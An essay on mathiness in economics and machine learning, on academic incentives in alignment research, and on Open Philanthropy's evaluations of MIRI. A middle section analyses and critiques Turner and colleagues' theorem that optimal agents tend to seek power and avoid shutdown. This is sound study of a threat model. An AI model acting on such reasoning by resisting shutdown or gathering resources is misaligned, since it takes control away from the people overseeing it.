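*Mathiness in economics*, a roundup by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, summarizes how several economists replied to Romer. Chris House defended some hand-waving on side issues, because treating them fully can waste the reader's time, but agreed that authors should do the analysis properly when an issue is central to the paper. Joshua Gans pointed out that a few anecdotes don't show that a problem is pervasive, and wanted someone to test whether this one was. Noah Smith thought Romer's examples were typical of macroeconomics, where famous papers are full of equations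 that don't match anything observable.

The blog Information Transfer Economics (2015) objected that Romer's criticism of Lucas and Moll also relies on an unrealistic case, since nobody lives in an economy without innovation. The objection has some force, because if the switch took 50 years, an economist in year 200 would see growth in both versions. But Lucas and Moll claimed that the two versions were equivalent for an arbitrarily low rate of new knowledge, and the versions differ at such rates.

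Economists also disagree about which papers are examples of mathiness. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman use a formula in which wealth doubles relative to income when growth halves. Romer, following Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, argues that the formula hides a large change in saving. If growth fell from 3% to 1.5%, for example, people would have to raise their gross saving from 18% of income to 25%. Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* that it was Krusell and Smith's algebra that was unrealistic. A count of mathiness in economics journals would therefore depend heavily on who classified the papers.

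### Krugman's defense

In the late 1990s, Paul Krugman defended mathematical economics in *Two Cheers for Formalism*. He tested the charge that it was irrelevant by listing the last ten winners of the John Bates Clark Medal, which then went every two years to an economist under 40. They included Spence, two economists whose statistical techniques are widely used in practice, two empirical labor economists and Krugman himself. None of them worked mainly on perfectly competitive markets, and governments and businesses had paid well for advice based on the winners' research.

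The list is good evidence that economists gave their highest honors to useful work, but weaker evidence about ordinary careers. Krugman accepts that there is a lot of irrelevant mathematical modeling, but replies that most work in any field is mediocre and that nobody reads it. It still matters which kind of mediocre work gets people jobs. If departments prefer a candidate with a dull theorem to one with a dull survey of factory wages, they will fill up with theorists even if the medals go to economists who do useful work.

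Krugman also argues that many outsiders object to mathematics because it contradicts their views. In the 1990s, some writers claimed that poor countries would attract huge amounts of foreign investment while also exporting far more than they imported. They had left out the arithmetic that shows this is impossible. A country's current account (roughly, exports minus imports) and its capital account (the net inflow of investment) must add up to zero, so a country with a large net inflow must import more than it exports. Of 25 emerging economies listed in *The Economist* at the time, 20 had current account deficits.

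He also claims that models help economists discover things. Critics complained for decades that trade theory ignored large firms and the advantages of large-scale production, but he finds few clear ideas in their work. Progress came in the late 1970s, when economists began to build mathematical models of markets with these features.

Club Troppo's *Paul Krugman* (2018) is more critical of these models, arguing that their many ad hoc assumptions limit their practical relevance. It also argues that careful verbal reasoning became rarer partly because economists no longer needed it to get articles accepted. But it notes that Krugman had trouble publishing the early papers because referees doubted that formal models would help anyone understand the subject. Economics referees have therefore sometimes resisted formalism, in this case delaying work that later became standard.

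### The turn to data

Economics journals have since moved away from pure theory. In *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2012) classified every full-length article in the three leading general journals for one year in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. By the 2010s, the journals published far fewer purely theoretical papers and more studies using data their authors had collected. Galofré-Vilà found that theory's share of the top five journals kept falling between 2000 and 2024, while development, labor and public economics grew.

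The causes are harder to establish. Cheaper computers and better data may have made empirical work easier, editors may have changed their preferences, or young empirical economists may have replaced retiring theorists. Hamermesh's figures are some evidence against replacement as the whole explanation, because the share of older authors in these journals almost quadrupled in the last two decades he studied. But some of those older authors may have done empirical work all along.

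Timing could help separate the other two explanations. If cheaper data caused the change, empirical work should have grown at about the same time in working papers and minor journals. If editors led the change, the top journals should have changed first, and economists seeking tenure should have followed. Heckman and Moktan found that a young economist's career depends heavily on a few journals, which makes the second explanation plausible.

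The turn to data addresses part of Leontief's complaint. He criticized theorists, but also economists who kept fitting new formulas to the same datasets, and Hamermesh found that authors increasingly collect their own data. The growth of development, labor and public economics is also modest evidence of greater relevance, since these fields study poverty, work and taxes.

But an empirical paper can also fail to answer the question that motivated it. Suppose an economist wants to explain why some countries stay poor, then runs a flawless experiment on whether text message reminders get villagers to save. The experiment may impress referees as a hard proof does, because they can see the skill in it, but they may learn just as little from it about why countries stay poor.

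In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that economics still rewards "hard" work over "soft" work, long after the decline of pure theory began, and that economists therefore neglect important topics that are difficult to study in a "hard" way. He attributes the bias partly to economists' pride in being more rigorous than other social scientists, and partly to their wish to look clever when up for promotion. He also thinks economics attracts people who care too much about hardness, so hiring would preserve the bias even if promotion committees dropped it.

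Akerlof's claim is difficult to test because nobody can count the papers that economists didn't write. Researchers could ask finance ministries and central banks which questions they most need answered, then check how often papers in the top journals address them. The results would support Akerlof if the neglected questions were the ones that are hard to study with precise methods, and would count against him if neglect had little to do with method.

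Economics has corrected its heavy reliance on pure theory, at least in its leading journals, but it is much less clear that economists now reward relevance over technique. Decades after the shift to data began, Akerlof (2020) and Heckman and Moktan (2020) were still calling for changes to publication and promotion.

### Hiring in computer science

The evidence on hiring in computer science is thin. The main source, the Computing Research Association's hiring guidance by Amato and colleagues, is based on the observations of experienced insiders rather than on job histories, which Heckman and Moktan analyzed. It also covers only the number of papers and the prestige of the venue, so it doesn't show whether a candidate with more theorems is more likely to be hired.

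Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence that a small number of elite universities train most new tenure-track professors. Where that is true, the habits of a few departments can spread quickly, whether those habits are proving theorems or running large experiments. Many machine learning graduates go to work for companies, and a company that needs working software has less reason to hire for elegant proofs. Those graduates no longer train students, so even if companies judge relevance well, their hiring may do little to change what universities teach.

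Researchers could use public records to test whether hiring rewards unnecessary theorems. They could take several hundred people who finished machine learning doctorates in the same years, match them by subfield, university, and number of papers at the main conferences, and have specialists judge how much of each person's published mathematics supports the papers' main claims. If graduates with more unnecessary theorems got more faculty jobs than similar graduates with fewer, hiring would be rewarding the theorems directly. If the two groups did equally well, any effect of theorems on hiring would have to come through the number of papers conferences accept.

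## Does academic publishing push alignment research towards formalism?

Alignment researchers who want university jobs face the same hiring committees as other computer scientists. But many work at companies or nonprofits, or live on grants from donors worried about AI risk, and can build a career without a conference paper. They can also post results on the Alignment Forum as soon as they have them. They have therefore had to decide whether academic publication is worth the effort, and they disagree about how it would affect their research.

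### The case for academic standards

Forum posts reach few people outside the alignment community, so a machine learning researcher with the right expertise may never see them. A researcher who does may struggle to identify the claims in them, because many posts don't connect their ideas to code or mathematics. The researcher may also assume that an author with a solid result would have published it in an academic venue.

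Authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose turning a forum post into a paper takes four weeks, the reviewers' comments save the author one week of later work, and the paper saves each of ten outside researchers a week. The field, including the author, gains seven weeks overall, even though the author loses three. With only two outside readers, the field would lose a week. The argument therefore depends on how many outsiders would use the paper, and many published papers have hardly any careful readers.

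Researchers held to academic standards may also find that they are making less progress than they think. Someone who writes only for like-minded readers may never learn that another field solved the problem decades ago, or that a key step doesn't work.

Rigor in this argument can mean definitions and proofs, or careful experiments. Forum users have long argued about "optimization" in AI systems. Without a definition or an experiment, two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is optimizing. A definition might settle the argument or show that it was only about a word. Proofs also help, because a mathematician has to state assumptions that an essayist can leave unstated, such as that an AI system is a rational agent with one fixed goal.

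Even supporters of rigor don't want it at every stage of research. One sensible rule is to let new ideas be rough, and to ask for definitions and experiments once a large literature exists and its authors keep misunderstanding each other.

Researchers who stay out of academic venues may simply dislike formatting papers and answering reviewers. A more cynical explanation is that they are protecting themselves from competition by more skilled outsiders who would improve on their work. But forum posts are free and public, so they offer little protection.

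If authors won't publish voluntarily, funders could make publication a condition of their grants. Opponents point out that thousands of academics already work under that condition, and that a few more would make little difference. Supporters answer that funders aren't paying those academics to work on alignment.

### What publication costs

Opponents of a general push to publish think it would cut useful research by half or more for some people and projects. Part of the loss is the time it takes to write for a conference and deal with its reviewers. But the four weeks in the example are a small loss compared with the year a researcher may spend on a less important problem, chosen because reviewers will accept the answer. Comparing the forum version of a paper with its published version wouldn't reveal this larger loss, because the author would have chosen the problem before writing either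 one.

The claim that authors publish too little also assumes that they gain little from papers. University professors gain a great deal, so they have reason to publish too much, while researchers who live on grants from AI risk donors may have reason to publish too little. Since both sides can be right about different people, a single rule for the whole field is hard to defend.

Publication may also change researchers' taste. Academics learn that finished work is supposed to be new, on a topic that colleagues currently care about, and visibly laborious. Reviewers can slip into rewarding difficulty for its own sake. An author whose useful idea takes two sentences to explain can't publish just those two sentences, so they add formal definitions, toy environments and a long review of earlier work.

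Some of those extra pages are worth having. Readers can't check a theorem without its proof, and people who doubt that a method can work may need to see it running. A subtle point may also take twenty pages to explain, whether in a paper or a blog post. The more serious worry is that researchers who have absorbed academia's idea of success will pass over simple ideas from the start, and could sincerely deny that they are writing for reviewers.

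Computer scientists who criticize their own field say that it dismisses speculative and conceptual research, undervalues careful studies of how existing systems fail, and puts too much weight on an "algorithmic contribution", meaning a new method. The bias they describe is not specific to theorems. A reviewer who shared it could reject a conceptual alignment paper for having no computational results, and adding a theorem might not help. The weak link between equations and review scores at ICLR fits this account better than it fits a general preference for mathematics.

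Conferences have begun to make a little room for conceptual arguments. NeurIPS (2025) opened a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of presenting a new method or result. It received nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and initial checks. The organizers accepted 40 of those, about 8%, a far lower rate than the main conference's. They attribute the low rate partly to their strategy for the pilot, so it doesn't show that reviewers thought poorly of the papers, but researchers with conceptual arguments still had far fewer places to compete for.

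Some alignment researchers would ask for clarity instead of rigor. They consider rigor a useful proxy for clarity, but worry that authors will pursue rigor for its own sake. A long proof can leave its relevance to AI unclear, and an essay can explain an unfamiliar problem clearly without any proof or experiment. Their opponents doubt that anyone can be clear about a technical subject without definitions or experimental details. The harm from demanding rigor is hard to see, because people can point to the rigorous work a field has produced but not to the rough ideas that nobody pursued. A compromise would be to require rigor in about half of a researcher's output and give no extra credit for more.

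### A theorem about power

A well-known theorem about AI systems and power is a good test of these arguments. Since at least 2008, some researchers have argued that highly capable AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Skeptics replied that these researchers were attributing human instincts to machines.

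In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. NeurIPS accepted a much revised version in 2021 and chose it for a spotlight talk. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Venue Overview* lists 260 spotlights from 9,122 submissions, or about 3%.

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have a finite set of states, and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count.

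Turner's informal introduction to the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a small game. The agent first chooses between eating candy and waiting. If it waits, it then chooses between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are final states, which the agent never leaves. If long-run reward counts most, only the final state's reward matters.

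Suppose the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Candy is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the agent should wait. Waiting is therefore optimal for two thirds of these reward functions, even though none of them rewards the agent for keeping its options open.

The theorem extends this counting to much larger MDPs. It covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Suppose actions A and B lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, such as final states or endless loops, and A's set contains a copy of B's, with different states in the same pattern. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favor A as favor B. In the game, A is waiting and B is eating the candy.

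They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it at a state s by averaging over reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can earn starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power at candy is 1/2, because the agent can get only one random reward. At wait it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. Waiting leads to more power than eating the candy, and it is usually optimal.

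Shutdown can be modeled as a state that the agent never leaves. Suppose the agent could instead settle in any of 999 other states, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown then has the highest reward in only one of every 1,000 ways to arrange those rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

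### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. If they give shutdown the highest reward, an optimal agent will shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be right but isn't part of the theorem.

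The paper's title is also broader than the result. For example, suppose an agent starts in the first of five rooms in a row, with one-way doors between them, and can stay in any room or move on to the next. Staying in the first room keeps all five available, so it preserves the most power. But if each room is equally likely to be the best, the agent should move on four times out of five. The theorem doesn't cover this choice because the outcomes of staying and moving overlap.

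Randomness may also keep the theorem from applying. Suppose one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves unpredictably. A player who dies now is certain to reach one particular final screen, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular one. Surviving still seems to offer more options, but its outcomes may not contain an exact copy of the outcome of dying, which the theorem requires. Turner and colleagues say that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave approximate copies to future work.

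The fear behind the research is that AI systems will take power from people, but the agent in the theorem has no opponents. Its power is its ability to collect rewards in an environment that follows fixed rules. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power would take power from others. They only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. An early version of the paper presented a theorem as showing that such agents usually acquire resources.

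The largest gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Finding the best possible policy for anything like the real world would take an impossible amount of computation. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, people can say a good deal about the programs that play well but know almost nothing about perfect play.

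Reward also plays a different role in training than in the theorem, where it defines what the agent is trying to achieve. In training, it is a signal that a program uses to adjust a neural network. If engineers reward a robot whenever a floor becomes clean, an optimal policy might resist shutdown forever to have more floors to clean. The trained robot may have learned only to sweep when its camera detects dirt, or it may have learned something more dangerous, and the theorem doesn't predict which.

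### How Turner and others judged the result

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that the paper's picture of reward is so unrealistic that it may damage readers' intuitions. He added that follow-up work treats reward functions more realistically and no longer relies on optimal policies.

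Others have also questioned the theorem's relevance. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that such theorems don't establish a strong enough form of instrumental convergence to support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival. An Alignment Forum post, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, objects that parts of the formal model don't match the ordinary ideas they stand for. This mismatch matters if the aim is to learn about future AI systems, though not if it is only to prove a theorem. To make the research more relevant, the post proposes a model that is closer to intuition but harder to work with mathematically.

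Defenders of the theorem compare it to a physics problem about a frictionless slope. They argue that optimal agents are easier to analyze than imperfect ones, and that researchers can add the complications later. Critics reply that a simplified model helps only if it describes the same phenomenon. An optimal policy for a small MDP is like a complete table of correct moves, and studying it may not explain much about how a system with limited computing power makes decisions. Turner defended the frictionless approach at first but later accepted the criticism and said that ignoring it had made the work much less useful.

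The result might still apply to an AI system that makes plans to pursue an explicit goal. The system's goal would then take the place of the reward function, and the counting argument would show that many such goals favor keeping options open. The theorem's relevance therefore depends on how future systems work internally. Turner's note removes one argument that trained systems will seek power, but it doesn't show that they won't.

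The theorem has also helped with persuasion. At Google DeepMind, for example, it has helped introduce reinforcement learning researchers to instrumental convergence, because they are more receptive to a formal NeurIPS paper than to an informal essay. Supporters of academic publication hope for this kind of reach, but it is only a benefit if readers also learn what the theorem assumes. Someone who reads only the title could come away believing that mathematicians have proved a central argument about AI risk. That would be a mild form of mathiness on the reader's part, even though Turner and colleagues state the theorem's limits openly.

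The case partly supports the argument that rigor exposes a lack of progress. People who argued informally about power-seeking had often assumed that agents maximize a fixed goal perfectly. Once Turner and colleagues wrote that assumption into a theorem, critics could ask whether any trained system satisfied it. But critics didn't need a long proof to raise this objection. They could have raised it as soon as someone proposed to study optimal policies, and some did so years before Turner accepted it.

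It is less clear that academic publishing pushed Turner toward the theorem. He began the work in 2019 because instrumental convergence seemed like it should be provable, and he explained it on the forum as well as in the paper. He later regretted not leaving the subject sooner. He came to think it had attracted him partly because problems with clear boundaries felt comfortable and proving new theorems felt good. He had also wanted to look smart and be safe from criticism, and a correct proof helps with that in any venue.

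A spotlight is also weak evidence of what reviewers prefer. NeurIPS (2021) assigned a random 10% of that year's submissions to two panels, each with its own area chair and the usual number of reviewers. When one panel recommended a paper for a spotlight, the other was more likely than not to reject it.

Some of the changes between versions look like the polish Ellison describes. The later theorems no longer require the rewards for different states to be independent draws from the same distribution. This made the result more general and somewhat more realistic, since nobody expects real tasks to have independent rewards, but it did nothing to close the gap between optimal policies and trained systems. The paper's more cautious claim about resources was also an improvement. Either reviewers or forum critics could have prompted these changes, so they don't show which kind of venue was more helpful.

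### Tractable problems, formal or not

Some critics of alignment research think its main problem is that researchers choose questions they can make progress on and avoid the ones that matter most. They think researchers do this as readily with experiments as with theorems, so people who complain about formalism are overlooking the main problem. LeCun made a similar complaint about convex methods in machine learning.

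Turner's record fits this diagnosis. NeurIPS also gave him a spotlight in 2020 for a mainly experimental paper, which tested a way to stop an agent from causing side effects in a simulated world. Turner later called that method pointless for aligning advanced AI, although he has since suggested that it might be useful in AI agents. The conference thus honored both a theoretical paper and an experimental one, and he came to doubt the relevance of both. At the end of 2022 Turner moved to experimental work on the inner workings of neural networks, partly to have a more concrete effect, and that work attracted dozens of follow-up papers. This is only one career, but a preference for theorems doesn't explain it well.

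Rewarding finished work could produce this pattern. Suppose a researcher can choose between a theorem about idealized agents, an experiment on a current model, and a basic question about what it means for an AI system to have a goal. The theorem and the experiment each have an 80% chance of success, and the basic question has a 5% chance. If a success earns one unit of credit and a failure earns none, the expected credit is 0.8 for either the theorem or the experiment and 0.05 for the basic question.

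The right choice for the field depends on how much an answer to the basic question would be worth. If it were worth 30 times as much as either of the other results, its expected value would be 1.5, and the researcher should attempt it. At ten times as much, its expected value would be 0.5, and the credit system would be steering the researcher correctly. The break-even point is 16 times. Nobody can measure these numbers for alignment, so people who agree about the incentives can still disagree about whether they do any harm.

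The example also assumes that a failed attempt has no value, which is too harsh. An attempt to define what it means for an AI system to have a goal may fail but still show later researchers which definitions don't work. Theorems about simple models can also help if they lead to better questions. Choosing a tractable problem is a mistake only when solving it brings nobody closer to solving the problem that motivated the work, and researchers often can't know this in advance.

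The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If reviewers overvalue formalism, conferences could ask for fewer theorems and more experiments. If reviewers overvalue tractability, the same change would only move researchers from easy theorems to easy experiments. Funders could instead pay for serious attempts at important problems, whether or not they lead to papers. Funders would then have to judge researchers who may have neither a proof nor an experimental result after several years of work.

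## How did a funder judge formal alignment work on difficulty and on relevance?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on the dangers of advanced AI, had to decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2013. It had produced proofs, but few people were qualified to judge their value. Most evaluators give a paper a single verdict, so readers can't tell how much of it reflects the difficulty of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy asked about difficulty and relevance separately and published many of the answers.

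### Who judged what

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It asked for a selection weighted towards newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more new hires. Its four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt later co-wrote the critique of mathiness in machine learning. Christiano had worked with MIRI on earlier papers, which was another reason to prefer recent ones.

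Two advisors reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, heard the fifth result in person. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer.

The outside reviewers estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The suggested answers on the form ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it. The reviewers also judged how much each result helped with MIRI's immediate problem, which was how to reason well without the time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Only the advisors judged whether solving that problem would make AI safer.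 A result could therefore be irrelevant because it didn't help with the reasoning problem or because that problem didn't matter for safety.

### The papers and their reviewers

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th digit of π. Standard probability theory gives the statement "it is a 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the definition of π already determines the digit, but a sensible person would say about 1/10.

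"Inductive Coherence" defines a standard for programs that keep revising such probabilities, and proves that a program can meet it. For example, the probabilities have to respect known logical relationships between statements. In an outside review included in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer asked why anyone should care about the particular properties in this definition. The reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw little use for them. The paper's program takes double-exponential time. If its nth revision took 2^(2^n) steps, the third would take 256 steps, and the number of steps for the tenth would have 309 digits. A decision-maker would have to stop the program early, and the reviewer suspected that there was no general way to tell how far the current probability was from the final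 one. The reviewer wrote that the authors "do not seem to be thinking about these motivational issues".

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about predicting the results of longer and longer computations, where feedback arrives later and later. Suppose a forecaster answers one question per step and learns the answer to the nth question 2^n steps later. After 1,000 steps, it has seen only nine answers, which may be too few to show which of several experts to follow. The paper shows that the forecaster can still approach the best possible predictions if one of the experts is already making them. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof and called it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it.

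"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that reasons about software like itself. A program that rewrites its own code might first require a proof that the new version is safe. But Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for such proofs can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully verify a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for an existing proof checker that gets around this by using stronger assumptions at each level. A program with enough assumptions for ten generations of successors can approve a successor with enough for nine. The outside reviewer praised the work but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the tool on any self-updating program, although such programs motivated the work.

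"Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, proposes a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms. Its reviews were very mixed, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish them. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

The table compares the published judgments of difficulty with the advisors' ratings of how promising each paper was for AI safety.

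| Paper | Outside estimates of difficulty | Advisors' ratings of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | About 20 people in the world could start at once and would need under a year | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| Inductive Coherence | None given | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Asymptotic Convergence | A day or two for a competent graduate student, or a couple of weeks for an expert and longer for a correct write-up | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

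At least one advisor judged difficulty and relevance separately. They thought "Proof-Producing Reflection" was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, using logic only where it helped, and doubted that a problem about proofs would matter for such systems.

The advisor who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" gave its lack of a technical contribution as the reason for rating its promise low. They weren't confusing difficulty with relevance. They meant that the result added little to what researchers already knew, and such a result can't do much for safety whatever its topic. It would have been a mistake to infer relevance from a large technical contribution, but no reviewer did so in the published reviews.

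### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with "Proof-Producing Reflection" as the notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

On relevance, the advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

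The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, which was still about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. In September, MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had ever received.

We can't infer from the grant whether difficulty or relevance mattered more to Open Philanthropy, because it judged MIRI's work unfavorably on both. It might have given nothing based on the technical reviews alone. It gave money partly because it credited MIRI with explaining early on why it would be hard to give AI systems the right values, and with drawing capable people into the field. It also considered that the reviewers might be wrong and that MIRI's staff had given a lot of time to the review.

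### A forecast of the reviews

MIRI had expected a cool reception. Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, to predict them. Soares (2016) published his forecasts, along with replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table gives his probability that reviewers would call each paper "good" rather than "meh" or "bad".

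| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisors, on progress by MIRI's standards | Advisors, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | Slightly under 45% | About 20% |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | About 45% | About 20% |

Soares correctly predicted that the reviewers would mostly be unimpressed, but he gave only a 10% chance of outside praise to the paper that ended up receiving the most praise. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one reviewer did, he accepted that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

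MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, poor reviews should have changed the funder's view only slightly. Suppose the chance of a poor review was 80% if MIRI had made progress and 95% if it hadn't. A funder who started out thinking progress was as likely as not should then have lowered that estimate only to 46%. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction and be right. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction and replied that it saw no compelling alternative way to judge progress, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

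Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had gone further in an email that Soares reprints. He wrote that people competing to look impressive are drawn to problems whose proofs look like "costly signals of intelligence", an idea close to Spence's account of education. He expected the techniques people would eventually use in a safe AI to have very simple cores. Each might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think it obvious. On this view, MIRI's hardest-looking results came from areas where its researchers were still confused.

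Yudkowsky's argument is a fair answer to the complaint that the results were easy, and he made it before anyone had complained. It doesn't address the outside reviewers' question of whether the definitions fit the problem, because a simple idea also has to fit its problem.

Soares answered that existing theories of ideal reasoning describe procedures that no computer could carry out even with unlimited time, so a procedure that takes double-exponential time was progress. He also agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" describes a method that respects logical relationships between statements. "Asymptotic Convergence" describes one that learns from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π, a program would consider a 3 and a 5 equally likely for a distant digit. Soares thought the interesting discovery was that the simple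 ways of doing these two things didn't work together. Because reviewers assessed the papers one at a time, they were unlikely to give MIRI credit for this discovery.

He traced the wider disagreement to two other questions that reviewers couldn't have answered by checking proofs: how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

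### Theory-building and theorem-proving

That November, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* the decision to donate despite not fully endorsing MIRI's work. Cotton-Barratt thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair because much of MIRI's contribution lay in stating vague problems in technical terms, after which the solutions may not be hard. The review seemed to have measured how impressive the theorems were, which is a decent guide to the researchers' ability, but Cotton-Barratt cared more about "theory-building" than "theorem-proving".

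One of the funder's reviewers replied that they had judged both, citing the outside reviews of "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence". The outside reviewers considered whether the definitions made sense and whether the results meant what MIRI said they did. Cotton-Barratt accepted that theory-building had been a significant part of the review.

The reviewer and Cotton-Barratt still disagreed about how to judge a definition. The reviewer thought it mattered both whether a definition fits the original problem and how much researchers can prove with it. Cotton-Barratt replied that a good definition sometimes makes the answer to an important question obvious, without any sophisticated mathematics. If that is right, a reviewer who expects rich theorems will undervalue some of the best definitions. But a useless definition can also have short proofs, so a lack of hard mathematics doesn't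 count in a definition's favor.

The other difference was over how to interpret MIRI's trouble explaining itself. Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had sometimes failed to explain an idea and then succeeded more than a year later. A skeptic would say that if researchers can't explain the value of their work after so many hours of conversation, the work may not have much value. The published reviews are compatible with both views.

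The comparison with a graduate student had another weakness. MIRI had also proposed a paper on a problem in game theory, and Soares gave the paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it. The papers reviewed were therefore a poor sample of the most impressive work MIRI could do, though they may have been a reasonable sample of what new staff would do.

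### Why the grant grew

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. The funder had said in 2016 that a renewal was likely, so the increase needs more explanation than the renewal itself.

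Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) gives two main reasons for a large grant to MIRI. First, the funder had made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of "Logical Induction", the written version of the fifth result. MIRI describes the paper as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone can prove or refute them. The paper grew out of attempts to combine the strengths of the two papers on logical uncertainty that had failed to impress reviewers.

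The funder didn't name the reviewer or publish the review. It described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field and at least one of the funder's close advisors considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

Open Philanthropy's explanation suggests that technical quality influenced the funding more than relevance did. The funder introduces the review by recalling its earlier difficulty in judging that quality, and adds that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical of the research's value. It doesn't report any new argument that agent foundations would make AI safer, but it thought the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become much more robust.

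A judgment of quality can reasonably have that effect even if nobody changes their mind about relevance. Suppose a funder thinks a line of research has a 10% chance of mattering, and that the team has a 30% chance of succeeding at it if it does. The chance of a useful result is 3%. If an expert's praise raises the second figure to 60%, the chance doubles to 6%, although the research is no more likely to matter. This is the legitimate use of difficulty as a guide to ability. The reviewer may also have praised the paper's relevance, and an interest in AI safety makes that more likely, but outsiders can't check.

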